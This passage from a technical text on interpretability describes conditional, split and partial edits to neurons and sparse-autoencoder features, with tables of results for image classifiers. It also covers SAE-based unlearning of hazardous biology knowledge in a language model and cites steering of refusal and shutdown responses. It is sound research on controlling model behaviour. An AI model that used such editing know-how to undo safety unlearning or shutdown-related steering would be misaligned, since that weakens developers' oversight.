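If a unit fails these tests, the developer can still suppress it, but only where the unwanted use occurs. *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the need for this with an image classifier that recognises horses partly by the hurdles they jump over. Suppressing the hurdle direction also suppresses stripes, which the classifier needs to recognise zebras.

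The global edit in these experiments sets an activation's component along the unwanted direction to its average on images without the unwanted object. The conditional edit first runs the model normally. Depending on the version, it then applies the same change only if a linear detector finds the object, only if the model predicts a class associated with the object, or only if both are true. One test used photographs of skin lesions, in which plasters, pen marks and reflections were spurious cues. The table shows accuracy for the version that required both conditions.

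| Network and images | No edit | Global edit | Conditional edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, images without the cues | 83.3% | 61.0% | 83.0% |
| VGG16, images without the cues | 79.5% | 63.8% | 79.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0, images without the cues | 85.3% | 51.5% | 84.4% |
| ResNet18, reflection added to every image | 50.1% | 45.1% | 50.3% |
| VGG16, reflection added to every image | 20.1% | 56.8% | 27.4% |
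| EfficientNet-B0, reflection added to every image | 57.9% | 51.7% | 63.0% |

The condition prevented nearly all the damage to images without the cues, but in VGG16 it also prevented most of the repair. Requiring only the predicted class raised accuracy on the altered images to 47.7%, while requiring only the detector raised it to 27.6%. So the detector probably missed many of the added reflections, even though it was 93.4% accurate on held-out images.

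The better condition for applying the edit also depends on the task. In a test with computer-generated birds, a green box made ResNet18 choose the wrong species. Using the detector to decide when to apply the edit raised accuracy on birds with the box from 12.1% to 97.0% and barely affected accuracy on birds without it. Using the predicted class instead lowered accuracy on birds without the box from 98.8% to 40.1%, the same drop as with the global edit.

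Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, applied the same idea to a language model, Gemma-2-2B. They wanted to remove hazardous knowledge of biology. They chose features in much the same way as the SAEBench biology test, then computed for each input

ρ = (tokens on which at least one selected feature is active) / (all tokens)

If ρ exceeds a threshold, the method sets the selected features to a large negative value on every token, and otherwise it changes nothing. The threshold is the 95th percentile of ρ on Wikipedia text, so about 5% of Wikipedia passages would trigger the edit. With a higher threshold, more hazardous questions fail to trigger it, while a lower one does more damage to general knowledge.

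Muhamed and colleagues tested the method on questions that the original model always answered correctly. Accuracy on hazardous biology fell to 29.6%, where guessing would give 25%. An earlier method that suppressed features wherever they were active left it at 59.2%. Accuracy on general questions was still 99.3%. Those questions covered history, geography, computer science and human ageing, with the largest drop, to 97.6%, in human ageing. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often a medical student's question would trigger the edit.

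A second test did use closely related material. The model had to forget the Harry Potter books while keeping what it had learned from a fan encyclopedia about them. Its score on the books fell by 94.7%, and its score on the encyclopedia rose by 5.2%. Conditions can therefore sometimes separate closely related subjects, but a developer has to test each pair.

A conditional edit moves the question of consistency from the unit to the condition. Suppose the company suppresses the flattery unit only when a detector reports flattery. If the detector responds to 95% of the flattery on which the unit is active and to 5% of the condolence letters, the edit's precision is

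17,100 / (17,100 + 100) ≈ 99%

After the funeral homes sign up, precision is still 17,100 / (17,100 + 1,000), or about 94%, compared with 47% for the unconditional edit. But if the detector mistakes 80% of condolence letters for flattery, precision falls to 52%, which is only slightly better than the unconditional edit. The company should therefore test the detector in the same ways as the unit.

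A conditional edit also needs a rule for when to check its condition. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) checks only the prompt, so it misses an unwanted subject that first appears in the reply. Its results also depend heavily on the choice of layer and threshold. *GAPS* (2026) decides separately for each neuron at each step of the reply. *Human Interventions as Labels* requires two detectors to agree before it edits a token, which should reduce false triggers but cause more misses.

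### Splitting a mixed unit

Sometimes a neuron has two uses that depend on different inputs from the layer below. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, used this to split neurons in image classifiers. For each of the 100 images that activated a neuron most, they estimated how much each lower neuron i contributed:

Rᵢ = aᵢ × ∂A/∂aᵢ

Here aᵢ is the lower neuron's activation, A is the activation of the neuron being split, and the derivative measures how much A changes with aᵢ. They then grouped images with similar lists of contributions, usually into two groups, and treated each group as a separate virtual neuron. One neuron split into a virtual neuron for hairy dogs and one for mazes, and another split into one for lipstick and one for boars. They assigned each new image to the virtual neuron whose average list was closest to the image's own.

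As measured with CLIP, the images within each group were more alike than when the researchers grouped them by the activations in the neuron's own layer. Those activations reflect everything in a picture, so for a neuron that responded to vegetation on the horizon, they also varied with whether the picture contained boats or aeroplanes.

A developer could use this for deletion by switching the neuron off only when an image belongs to the maze group, which makes splitting a form of conditional edit. Dreyer and colleagues leave such corrections to future work. Their groups come from the strongest examples, so if a use occurs only at weaker activations, the method would assign it to an existing group. They also fix the number of groups in advance, although some neurons appeared to have three uses.

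Assigning each image to one group also fails when both uses occur in the same image. Suppose a neuron's activation is A = 2a + 3b, where a responds to fur and b to maze-like lines. In an image with a = 4 and b = 3, fur contributes 8 and lines contribute 9. Switching the neuron off removes all 17, while cutting only the connection from b would remove the 9 and keep the 8 for fur. This proposed edit would work only if b is itself consistent.

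### Removing part of the contribution

A developer can also remove a fraction s of a unit's contribution:

x′ = x − s fᵢ(x) vᵢ

Removing a fraction s of the unit's activation is zero ablation at s = 1 and leaves the model unchanged at s = 0. If benefit and harm are both proportional to s, a smaller fraction shrinks them in the same proportion and cannot turn a bad edit into a good one. Partial removal can help when harm grows faster than benefit, for example because a condolence letter still works without one warm phrase but not without all of them. Suppose the total benefit is 18,000s and the total harm is 24,000s². Full removal then has a net value of −6,000, while removing half has a net value of 9,000 − 6,000 = 3,000.

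The fraction can also vary with the input. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) sets the strength of an edit from the output of a trained detector, so an uncertain case receives a weaker edit. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) first checks whether a request concerns shutting the model down, then tries up to five strengths and uses the smallest one that changes the response enough. Both methods steer models rather than delete units, but a developer could choose s in the same way. The detector would still have to be accurate on the requests the model receives in use, because a confident mistake would trigger the edit at full strength.
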